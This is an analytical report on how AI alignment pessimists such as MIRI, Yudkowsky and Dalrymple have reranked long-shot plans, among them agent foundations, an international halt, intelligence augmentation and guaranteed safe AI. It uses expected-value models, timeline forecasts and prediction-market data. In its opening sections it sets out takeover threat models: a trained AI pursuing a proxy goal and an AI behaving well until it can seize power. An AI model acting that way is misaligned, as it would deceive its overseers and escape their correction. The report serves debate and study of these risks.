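# How alignment pessimists have revised their rankings of long-shot plans

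## Who the pessimists are and which long-shot plans they have backed

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. It matters most for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, because people may be unable to correct or switch off a system that outthinks them. In mainstream alignment work, companies train a current model, test how it behaves, look for faults and train it again.

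Some researchers expect alignment work to fail before somebody builds superintelligence. This report calls them pessimists, though they need not think that all is lost. Many back long-shot plans, which even supporters expect to fail but choose because the alternatives look worse. Their preferred plans have changed over the years. The best-known group spent years on mathematical theory and now campaigns for a worldwide stop to the development of smarter-than-human AI. Some pessimists came to prefer making people smarter. One prominent researcher built a programme around AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, then changed its direction.

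### Why they expect mainstream methods to fail

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives the fullest short statement of the pessimists' case in *The Problem* (2024). MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with something like today's methods and understanding.

The argument starts from how engineers make modern AI. They do not write its behaviour line by line. A training procedure adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can yet read off from those numbers what the system will pursue in circumstances it has not met. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and what it produced was creatures with a taste for sugar and fat. Those tastes tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might likewise leave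 an AI with a stand-in for the intended goal, one that matches it during training and comes apart from it later. ("Goal" implies no feelings. A chess program has one in the sense that it keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does.)

*The Problem* divides alignment into two unsolved problems. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal for the system, and inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into it at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental. Another difficulty is that engineers normally learn by failing, but a system strong enough to overpower humanity may allow only one failure, so lessons from weaker systems have to carry over on the first attempt. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

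Critics attacked that last step when the essay appeared on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate takes place. One pointed out that lessons often carry over between different conditions, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. One critic also thought an AI takeover would look about three times less likely if roughly human-level AI existed for three years before anything far stronger. A defender of the essay replied by comparing AI to a growing dragon. However slowly it grows, what its keepers learn from the harmless infant must work the first time they apply it to an adult that can burn down the city. The two sides therefore disagree about whether strong systems differ from weak ones in ways that would make the lessons fail, which nobody can safely test in advance. The critics' side conceded that the worry is serious where an AI might behave well only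 until it has the means to take power.

Pessimists of this kind also worry about time. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that alignment is probably solvable in principle, given a large research effort that might take generations, but that time seemed to be running short. A long-shot plan can therefore try to solve alignment directly, gain more time, or overcome the limits of the people working on it.

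### The people

- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and his essays gave rise to LessWrong.
- Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is MIRI's president and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky.
- Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant worked on mathematical theory at MIRI until 2024.
- Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly a researcher at MIRI, now works on genetic routes to higher human intelligence.
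- John Wentworth pursues his own theoretical programme outside MIRI.
- David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, is a software engineer who launched a £59 million British programme on mathematically assured AI and, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now advises it. ARIA is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research.
- Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour co-founded the AI company Conjecture and argue for a ban on superintelligence.

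### The plans

Agent foundations is mathematical research into what reasoning, goals and decisions are for an ideal or self-modifying agent. A typical question is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Its backers hope that a good enough theory would let engineers deliberately aim a powerful system at a goal, instead of training it and checking afterwards as they do today. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) proposes to clear up the basic confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find a good target among those concepts, and redirect the system towards it. His version therefore depends on interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

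A halt is an internationally enforced stop to the development of smarter-than-human AI. In setting out its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gave its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, which it called the most viable path. A halt buys time but does not itself align AI, so somebody must then use the time well. In a post listed in PulseAugur's *Researchers argue safe ASI requires a global ban on its development*, Leahy argues that people can build safe superintelligence only under a global ban on building it.

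Human intelligence augmentation would raise people's mental ability by genetic, neural or other biological means, so that smarter researchers could work on alignment. Genetic changes to embryos would take a generation to produce a working scientist, so this plan depends heavily on a halt.

Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Supporters expect the copy to have much the same thinking and values as the original person, which no one can assume of a trained AI. Sceptics reply that even a kind person, copied and given enormous power, could destroy everyone by accident, and that the necessary brain imaging is far off.

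Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs in which people use an AI's output only if it comes with a checked proof that it meets a safety specification, or a calculated bound on the risk that it doesn't. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits on a particular job such as balancing an electricity grid. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on the mathematics blog Azimuth, described the later aim as building a way to specify jobs for an AI and verify that it did them correctly. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, by a keen early supporter, called the original plan a moonshot but rated it the most credible alternative to scaling up the kind of network behind today's language models.

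### Which plan was the favourite, and when

| When | Who | Favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute | Building smarter-than-human AI sooner |
| About 2003 to 2012 | MIRI | Alignment research; from 2006, building a community around it |
| 2013 to 2017 | MIRI | Agent foundations |
| 2017 to 2020 | MIRI | Engineering-heavy alignment research, alongside the theory |
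| 2020 to 2022 | MIRI | No settled favourite |
| 2023 to 2026 | MIRI | A halt |
| By early 2024 | Yudkowsky and Soares personally | Human intelligence augmentation, including uploading, in time bought by a halt |
| 2023 to 2025 | Wentworth | Theory of agency and abstraction, then interpretability |
| 2023 to mid-2025 | Dalrymple | Guaranteed safe AI, with international governance |
| Late 2025 to 2026 | Dalrymple | Mathematical checking of software, with help from AI systems he considers nearly aligned |
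| 2024 to 2026 | Leahy and Alfour | A halt |

The history on MIRI's website describes its leaders between 2020 and 2022 as chasing "what scraps of hope remained". On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

The boundaries between rows are less exact than they look. MIRI gives different dates for its own turn to public campaigning. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) describes technical research as its main focus until about 2022. The history on its website dates the shift to communication to 2023, and a newsletter, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), refers to a strategy pivot in 2024. All three can be right, since leaders may lose faith in a plan a year or more before they announce another and hire for it. But anyone asking whether funding changed before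 opinions did has to decide which of those moments counts as the turn.

### What people say and what they pay for

A ranking is the order in which a person or organisation prefers the available plans. They can state it in words or show it by where they put their effort and money. Sometimes their words and actions agree. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares told Fortune he had put nothing into his retirement account for a decade, and that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

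MIRI's spending only partly matches its stated views. Its projected budget for 2026, about $8 million, included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. MIRI explains that most of its governance work falls under research, and that it supports only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. It therefore puts a halt well above alignment theory in its spending, as it does in its statements. The mismatch is on human augmentation, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend as humanity's route to solving alignment, although MIRI's two main teams work on communications and governance. A group can, without hypocrisy, think one plan essential and still spend on another that has to come first or that its staff are better able to carry out.

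A backer can also change what he funds without changing his stated view of a plan. In November 2025 Dalrymple's programme dropped a competition to fund teams that would develop specialised AI systems for its workflow. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reported this and said that conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Dalrymple said the competition was dropped because ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. If that is right, extra money for that part of the plan had become less valuable, and the cancellation is weak evidence that he thought less of the plan as a whole.

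### Changing one's mind and changing the membership

A revision is a change in one person's or one organisation's ranking. Dalrymple is the clearest personal example, because he has described several of his own revisions. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a conversation with Vals from early 2026, he recalled that he was not worried about AI in 2012. He became worried after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, because it suggested that strategic ability could arrive without wisdom. In 2023 he strongly favoured international governance. By the time of the conversation he saw little hope in it, expected AI development to turn out well by default, and put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still called unacceptable. By the definition above, he is no longer a pessimist. MIRI also looked to international agreements in 2023 and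 still did in 2026.

A group's favourite plan can change without any member changing their mind. Suppose ten researchers each have one vote, six for theory and four for a halt. If four of theory's supporters leave, the group prefers a halt by four votes to two. An observer who reads only the group's announcements will wrongly conclude that some of the researchers changed their minds.

MIRI (2024) reported in its June newsletter that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, and a comment on MIRI's behalf explained that the leadership no longer had enough hope in the work to keep supporting it. The leaders had revised their ranking, but there is little sign that the theorists had. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a catalogue of alignment research, lists later theoretical work by two of them, Demski and Garrabrant. Wentworth is a useful comparison because he worked through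 the same years of AI progress without such an employer. He wrote in 2025 that his plan had not changed much in the past few years.

### Three possible explanations

The favourites might have changed because researchers got new evidence about AI, politics or the plans themselves, and re-ranked the plans by expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability). If so, the changes should follow events that can be dated, and people with different employers and donors should also respond to those events, even if they do not all reach the same conclusion.

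A change in staff or leadership could produce the same public record as people changing their minds. If it did, each person's views should look much the same before and after the change, while the list of staff or leaders should differ.

The remaining possible explanation is funding. Donors or a government agency may have preferred one kind of work, and researchers may have switched to it for the money, or only the favoured projects may have survived. If so, grants should shift before researchers' strategies do, and work on plans that lose their funders should shrink even where supporters still believe in them.

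These explanations can all be true of one event. An organisation's leaders may change their minds because of new evidence and then part with staff who disagree, leaving fewer people to argue for the old plan. Money can slow the process as well as drive it. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser, and when it held one in 2025, it did not know how many of its earlier donors would support the new work. Reserves like these let an organisation change course before it finds out whether its funders agree.

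## When expected-value reasoning should change a ranking

People can describe almost any change of plan as a response to new evidence, so that explanation must be more specific before anyone can test it. With rough numbers for how long each plan takes, how likely it is to work and how much time is left, a small model can show which plan a careful pessimist should prefer and what sort of news should change that preference.

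### A slow programme against a halt

A plan succeeds if people finish it before anyone builds superintelligence and it then works. Its chance of success is the chance of finishing in time multiplied by the chance that it works once finished. If success is worth the same under every plan, ranking plans by expected value means ranking them by their chance of success.

Suppose a research programme needs 20 years and has a 5% chance of working if it gets them (all figures here are illustrative). A forecaster with a median timeline of m years thinks superintelligence is as likely as not to arrive within m years. If the risk of arrival is the same every year, the chance that it has not yet arrived halves every m years, so the programme has a 2^(−20/m) chance of getting its 20 years.

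The alternative is to campaign for a halt. If the campaign has a 2% chance of getting one, and a world with a halt has a 50% chance of ending well, the campaign has a 1% chance of leading to a good outcome.

| Median timeline | Chance of having 20 years | Programme succeeds | Halt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 63% | 3.1% | 1% |
| 9 years | 21% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 3 years | 1% | 0.05% | 1% |

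The ranking flips when the median falls to about 8.6 years, which leaves a one-in-five chance of having 20 years. A forecaster whose median drops from ten years to seven should therefore change the ranking, but a larger drop from 30 years to 20 gives no reason to switch.

That threshold depends heavily on the guesses. It is six years if the programme has a 10% chance of working, and 15 years if it has a 2.5% chance. Raising the chance of a halt from 2% to 5% moves it to 20 years. So two pessimists with identical timelines can back different plans without either making a mistake. A pessimist can also switch plans without changing timelines. At a median of 20 years, the programme succeeds 2.5% of the time, but if years of poor results cut its chance of working from 5% to 1%, that falls to 0.5% and the halt ranks higher.

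Forecasters with the same median timeline can also give the programme different chances of success. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a world where AI advances quickly and the median is three years, and 20% to one where progress stalls and the median is 50 years. Her overall median is only about four years, but the programme's chance of success is 0.8%, almost five times what the simple formula gives for that median. Nearly all of that chance comes from the world where progress stalls.

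Supporters of slow plans rely on this point. An August 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of embryos, addresses the common objection that AI will arrive within a decade or two, too soon for the children to help. *New cause area*, a post arguing for more work on human intelligence amplification, replies that nobody should be more than about 80% sure of getting human-level AI within 15 years. In the model, a forecaster who is 80% sure of that gives the 20-year programme a 0.6% chance of success, and one who is 60% sure gives it 1.5%, which is enough to put it ahead of the halt. The level of confidence can therefore change the ranking even among people who agree that AI will probably come soon.

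A halt has a deadline too. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate has a 79% chance of coming in time if the median timeline is nine years, 50% if it is three and 35% if it is two. Shorter timelines reduce a halt's chances by a much smaller factor than those of a 20-year programme. If timelines are short enough, they favour steps that people can take within months, such as companies agreeing to pause.

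### Why a halt is more than a rival

The two plans are connected, although the example has so far treated them as competitors. The halt's 50% has to come from what people do with the extra time, and slow programmes are a large part of that.

At a median of three years, the programme has a 0.05% chance of success without a halt. In the 2% of cases where governments agree to a halt, it gets its 20 years and its full 5% chance, which adds 0.1 percentage points. Two-thirds of its value therefore comes from those cases. If campaigners raised the chance of a halt from 2% to 10%, the programme's chance of success would rise from about 0.15% to 0.54%, even if its researchers did nothing differently.

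When the slow work should start also depends on how long a halt would last. People could build up the field after an indefinite halt began, but if the halt might collapse after ten or twenty years, researchers need to be well under way on its first day.

*New cause area* makes a similar claim about speed. It calls a pause the top priority, adds that "in the long run, you still need an out", and claims that getting one in 40 years instead of 50 is worth a good deal even on fairly aggressive timelines. This holds up at a median timeline of 15 years, the upper end of what the post means by aggressive, where the chance of finishing in time rises from 10% to 16%. At a median of three years, both chances are practically zero, so saving ten years makes almost no difference unless there is a halt. With a halt that has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, finishing in 40 years instead of 50 raises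 the chance of being in time from 36% to 45%.

The connection makes the record harder to interpret. Somebody who turns from theory to campaigning may have lost faith in theory, or may still believe in it and think it now needs time most. The two cases look the same in a list of activities, but they differ in what the person thinks should happen during the halt.

### Extra effort, and who supplies it

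A donor with a million pounds chooses where to add a little effort, not which plan the world will follow, so what matters to her is how much that effort raises a plan's chance of success.

Suppose the first £10 million spent on campaigning adds one percentage point to the chance of a halt, the next £10 million half a point, the next a quarter, and so on. Since a halt is worth a 50% chance of success, those instalments add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points to the chance that things end well. Suppose also that £10 million for the slow programme adds 0.3 points at a median of nine years. The first £10 million should then go to campaigning and the second to the programme. If the median were three years instead, the programme's 0.3 points would shrink to about 0.014, and the first six instalments should go to campaigning before the programme gets any.

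When plans have diminishing returns, new information should usually change how an organisation divides its resources among them, and seldom lead it to replace one with another entirely. An organisation needs a further reason to drop a plan outright. It may think that the plan has become nearly worthless, that others will fund it, or that the organisation itself can't manage two kinds of work well.

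Skills matter in the same way. Suppose a mathematician, compared with an average worker on each plan, can contribute ten times as much to theory as to a political campaign. At a median of nine years, the two plans have nearly equal chances in the first table, so she should stay with theory. At three years, the halt is about 20 times as likely to succeed, which outweighs her advantage in theory, so she should retrain. She should switch once the median falls to about three and a half years, well below the median at which an average worker should.

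One member of MIRI dissented from the 2023 turn, partly because they thought research was the institute's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. People can disagree in this way even if they agree on how likely a halt is. Because comparative advantage also differs from person to person, evidence alone should not move everyone at once, and writers and managers should move early while specialists move late or never.

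### Keeping score in log-odds

The best-known advice from pessimists on reasoning about small chances is Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022. He called survival unattainable and proposed that people work instead for "dignity", which he defined as an increase in humanity's log-odds of survival. MIRI's leaders later endorsed a clarification that only the title and a closing exchange were an April Fool's joke.

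The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds is one unit, called a bit. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% gains about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky's reason for using this scale was psychological. Somebody who thinks survival has almost no chance will find it hard to care about doubling that chance, because the result still rounds to zero. Measured in bits, the doubling is visible progress. Bits also add up, so ten doublings of the odds would raise humanity's chance from 0.1% to about 50%, though he told readers not to get their hopes up.

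Measuring plans in log-odds doesn't change which one a pessimist should choose when their effects are known, because whatever raises the probability of survival most also raises the log-odds most. With gambles, it can change the choice if people average the log-odds. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A safe project would certainly raise it to 2%, while a risky one has a 10% chance of raising it to 15% and otherwise leaves it at 1%. The risky project gives the better overall chance of survival, 2.4%, but its average gain in log-odds is only 0.4 bits, against one bit for the safe project. Averaging bits therefore biases people against long shots. If they correctly average the probabilities first and then convert to log-odds, the scale makes no difference to the choice.

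The log-odds scale is also a bad guide to how hard to work. Gaining one bit, which doubles the odds of survival, adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of survival at even odds but only a tenth of a point at 0.1%. Yudkowsky adjusted his own effort accordingly, writing that he had worked hardest when survival seemed nearer to 50% and was now trying a little less hard.

More of the post's practical advice is about avoiding convenient assumptions. Some people argue that since everyone dies unless their scheme works, they may as well assume that it will. Yudkowsky objected that people who reason this way do it again at each new obstacle. After three assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true, their plan fits only one possible world in a thousand. He also thought desperate schemes were usually harmful and drew resources from people preparing for kinds of good luck that nobody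 could specify in advance.

He corrected severely for optimism, writing that in a field this unforgiving, a scheme that looks 40% likely to work has no chance in practice. Applied literally, that rule would give both the slow programme and the halt in the example a zero chance of success, leaving no way to rank them. MIRI instead used ordinary expected-value reasoning in January 2024, when it justified the previous year's change of strategy by saying that policy work was very unlikely to succeed but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. The rule is more useful as a reminder that a first estimate, such as the programme's 5%, is probably too high, and that estimates for the plans with the most untested steps should be cut the most.

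### Playing to outs

Jeffrey Ladish answered within days with *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), which borrows its alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing defensively. It is better to identify the "outs", the cards that could still win the game, and play so that drawing one of them would be enough.

Ladish thought looking for outs was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity", but in a healthier frame of mind. Yudkowsky's phrase made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, whereas a player looking for outs is alert and trying to win. He did not claim to know of any outs in AI, and he thought much of the work would be looking for them. He also thought it legitimate to start on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts would probably never work out.

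Commenters saw a flaw in the comparison with cards, because a card player knows what is in the deck but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. People who play to the outs they can see may therefore destroy others they can't. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of surviving in ways nobody has thought of yet. A drastic scheme adds one percentage point through a known route, but by destroying trust or starting a race it cuts the chance of surviving through unknown routes by a quarter, or 1.25 points. The scheme lowers the overall chance of survival by 0.25 points, but its author will think it a success because he or she counts only the known route.

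Another commenter doubted that the advice would work for a large group, because a hundred people each playing to a different out, without shared leadership, might spend much of their effort undoing one another's work. Ladish accepted that harmful plans were a real concern but thought a shortage of plans was the bigger problem. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation.

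The commenters have the stronger argument about method. An expected-value calculation should include a plan's effect on every route to survival, including unknown ones, which favours plans that leave other people's options open. A halt does well by this measure if it can be lifted later, but badly if the attempt hardens opposition to all regulation. Ladish could still be right about morale, since a plan can't work if everyone is too demoralised to carry it out.

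Neither post gives a reason to prefer theory to a halt, or the reverse. Both explain how a pessimist can avoid errors when the odds are bad, but the ranking still depends on estimates of time, tractability and politics. If expected-value reasoning changed which plan pessimists favour, some of those estimates must have changed.

### How much time forecasters think is left

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). The poll used the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which is roughly AI at human level in all areas. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Most said under ten years, but one said 52. One such answer can raise a small group's mean a lot. If ten people had replied, the other nine would have averaged about 10.4 years.

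The example's inputs were illustrative, so it is not significant that its ranking flips at almost exactly nine years. A more serious problem is that the poll was taken only once, in the year MIRI changed direction. To show that timelines caused the change, one would want a similar poll from a few years earlier in which people gave longer timelines. The question was also about AGI, so people who expect a long gap between AGI and superintelligence think there is more time than their answers suggest.

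The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes revisions to its forecasts, which have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before then.

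Three months later they reversed direction and shortened their timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They define that milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly, but felt more confident in them because they had found better ways to estimate them.

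METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a multiplier that high by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. After METR's report, all the forecasters expected one in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at nearly every task before 2028.

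The forecasters used several methods, and most of the results fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's report was the largest single influence on them and several of the methods start from its estimate. If METR overestimated the acceleration, those results would all shift together. Still, the forecasters responded to evidence as they should. They had written down what they expected, and when something they had called unlikely happened, they changed their minds and named the cause.

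Other people changed their views at the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to METR's report. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose schemes Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2022, now thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

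With a median of two years, the 20-year programme in the example has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success unless there is a halt. The forecasters drew a similar conclusion about priorities and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They already had a published plan for such an agreement, so the evidence made an existing preference more urgent rather than giving them a new favourite.

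Timeline forecasts lengthened in late 2025. A move in the median from five years to nine raises the programme's chance of success from 0.3% to 1.1%. If timelines mainly determined the pessimists' rankings, those who accepted the longer forecasts should have rated slow plans higher that winter and lower again during 2026. Those who kept the same favourite throughout were either ignoring these forecasts or relying on some other estimate, such as the chance that alignment research works at all.

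### Yudkowsky's market on why AI might turn out well

Prediction markets offer another kind of estimate. On Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana, Yudkowsky set up a market on why AGI turns out well, if it does. The market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, counts an outcome as okay only if existing humans escape death and other awful fates and the future contains at least a fifth of the value it could have had. Answer A is the plan that Yudkowsky and Soares favour, a worldwide halt long enough to develop human augmentation, uploading or something similar.

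A was the leading answer around the time of MIRI's early 2024 strategy statement. Six later copies of the page show what happened next. Most are undated, but the number of traders gives their order. The copy with 553 traders lacks a July 2025 clarification that appears in all the others.

| Copy | A: halt, then augmentation or uploading | B: long delay, then alignment solved | I: progress slow enough to learn from | J: simple training just works | E: AI's own strange goals turn out fine |
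|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 553 traders | 5% | 7% | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| 559 traders | 7% | 5% | 8% | 17% | 3% |
| 578 traders | 1.7% | 5% | 9% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 582 traders | 1.1% | 9% | 7% | 17% | 1.5% |
| 585 traders | 1.3% | 6% | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 593 traders | 3% | 6% | 18% | 19% | 1.3% |

In the last column, answer E went from 1.5% to 33% and back to 1.3% as the number of traders rose from 582 to 593. No discovery about the goals of AI systems explains that swing. Few people trade, and small bets can move the price a long way. One trader reported that the site offered to lift an answer from 0% to 10% for three mana. Another pushed the answer about a new and more alignable kind of AI up to 80%. That trader's username also appears in a twin market with user-submitted answers, where "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" stood at 14%.

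The bets also create peculiar incentives, because the market may not pay out for many years and a trader can do better by guessing where other traders will push the price next than by thinking about AI. Nobody can collect after a catastrophe either, but this matters less than it seems because the question only concerns worlds where things go well. Yudkowsky also warned in the market's description that splitting good outcomes into 15 separate stories makes them sound more likely in total than they are.

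Even a perfect price would give a donor only a plan's share of the good outcomes, not its chance of success. In the worked example, the halt succeeds 1% of the time. If all routes to a good outcome had a combined 10% chance, the halt's share would be 10%. If they had a combined 50% chance, its share would be 2%, even though its chance of success would still be 1%. A's share could have fallen after early 2024 because traders lost hope in a halt, because they became more optimistic about ordinary training, or because a few people placed odd bets.

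The market shows a rough but persistent order. In all six copies, J ranks well above A, so these traders consistently thought that if AI goes well, easy alignment is a likelier reason than the pessimists' preferred plan. This is some evidence that MIRI was not simply following opinion among people who bet on such questions. The market does not show when anyone changed their mind.

### Predictions that could tell the explanations apart

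Each explanation for the changed favourites leads to different expectations about when people should move, which way and who they should be.

| If the cause was | When changes should come | Which way | Who should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence, weighed by expected value | Soon after events that alter estimates of time, tractability or politics | Towards faster plans and halts when timelines shorten, back towards slow plans when they lengthen; away from a plan after it fails | People with different employers and funders; specialists later than generalists |
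| Staff or leadership | When people join, leave or take charge | Towards what the newcomers or remaining staff already favoured | The organisation, while individuals keep their views and leavers carry on elsewhere |
| Funding | After grants begin, end or change their terms | Towards whatever funders will pay for, even against the evidence | Those who depend on the funder; those with large reserves late or never |

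Some observations fit every row. One would expect a turn towards a halt in 2023 if evidence about AI had changed, if people who believed in campaigning had taken over, or if donors had become more willing to pay for it. Suppose an observer starts at even odds between evidence and funding as the cause, and thinks the turn was 80% likely if the cause was evidence and 60% likely if it was funding. Seeing the turn should raise her probability for evidence only to 57%. Finding that a researcher changed plans against a funder's wishes should move her much further. If she thinks that is 60% likely given evidence and 10% likely given funding, it takes her from even odds to 86%.

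The expected-value explanation is especially easy to fit to a decision already made because it has so many adjustable inputs. With the median still at nine years and the halt at 1%, a theorist who gives the programme a 10% chance of working gets 2.1% and stays, while a campaigner who gives it 4% gets 0.9% and leaves. Both can justify their decisions with the same formula, and either could choose the input after choosing the plan, perhaps without noticing.

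Estimates written down before the event are much harder to distort, so the AI Futures Project's record is better evidence than a retrospective account. Pessimists have seldom published comparable numbers for the plans themselves, such as the chance that agent foundations would work given 20 years, or that governments would agree to a halt. So for most of the revisions, the best available test is whether their timing, direction and the people who made them match one row of the table better than the others.

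## MIRI's strategy statements from 2000 to 2022

Half a year before he co-founded the institute that became MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a plan for it, and its leaders have explained their choices in writing ever since. They rarely put numbers on those choices, but their writing shows when they preferred each plan, what they gave up for it, and what reason they gave before they knew how it would turn out.

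### Building superintelligence first

The original plan was almost the reverse of today's. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed creating smarter-than-human AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the abilities it gained each time. Volunteers would develop the core software in the open, as they had developed Linux, and companies would build an industry around it.

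Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built quickly because he thought it had to arrive before nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, which he considered the most likely cause of human extinction. In later statements MIRI also argued from a deadline, but by then it saw AI as the danger rather than the rescue.

Soon after the institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky dropped the plan for an open-source industry in favour of a small private team. He said that his own design document had given him a better understanding of seed AI, and that he might need fewer resources to build one. On a mailing list that September, Yudkowsky (2000) told a questioner, "We're here to build the superintelligence", and called this significantly more promising than any other available option.

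Alignment was a later addition to the institute's plan. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a design for a benevolent AI, which the institute called "Friendly AI". In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that this had only been a contingency plan, in case he was wrong to think that a superintelligence would work out the right morality for itself. He admitted first a 10% chance of error and then 20%, and each time he revised his argument so that it still supported racing ahead. The institute still meant to start coding as soon as it had the money.

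Yudkowsky stopped in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes reviewing his 1997 AI proposals and realising that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have ended in disaster. He had found a mistake in his own reasoning, and he doesn't mention an experiment or a program that misbehaved. He concluded that he should not go on until he knew it was safe.

The institute's plans changed less than this suggests. It had put theory ahead of writing code, but in May 2004 it was still recruiting programmers to build the world's first artificial general intelligence. Emerson (2004), the institute's director, reported in *The SIAI Voice* that the design was nearly complete but the theory of Friendliness needed a great deal more work. He promised not to start a project that might endanger humanity without proof that it would be good for everyone.

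### Building a community to find the theorists

Theory of that kind needed talented people, and in 2004 the development team had two confirmed members. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky hoped in April 2003 to attract very bright programmers with a book on rationality. He wrote much of the material as blog posts, which he finished in 2009, the year he started LessWrong. The institute ran its first Singularity Summit, a public conference, in 2006, and the next year it added fostering a research community to the mission on its tax forms.

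The institute had not entirely given up on building AI, however. In 2008 it helped fund OpenCog, an open-source general AI project led by Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research. According to Timelines, the institute later gave OpenCog less emphasis, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. MIRI's own summary of its history, in which alignment has been the focus since about 2003, omits this episode.

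In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Singularity Institute valued the community around its Summit and LessWrong as a source of money and researchers. The Summit drew about 1,000 people a year and LessWrong more than 100,000 visitors a month. The institute also planned to recruit at universities, programming contests and mathematical olympiads. Research on Friendly AI came first in its list of strategies, but if donations stayed level, Yudkowsky was to finish his rationality books before returning to that research. The institute already hoped that another organisation would take over the rationality training.

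### The move to mathematics in 2013

By April 2013 the training had moved to a separate organisation, the Summit had a new owner, and the institute had renamed itself MIRI. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, it announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013).

It gave several reasons. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige than MIRI, had taken up outreach. Research on strategy was valuable, but very few people could do it well. Mathematicians, by contrast, could work on a clearly stated problem without first accepting MIRI's views about AI. Two early signs were also encouraging. MIRI's first research workshop, with four participants in November 2012, had been "surprisingly productive", and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft of a recent result within hours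 of MIRI posting it.

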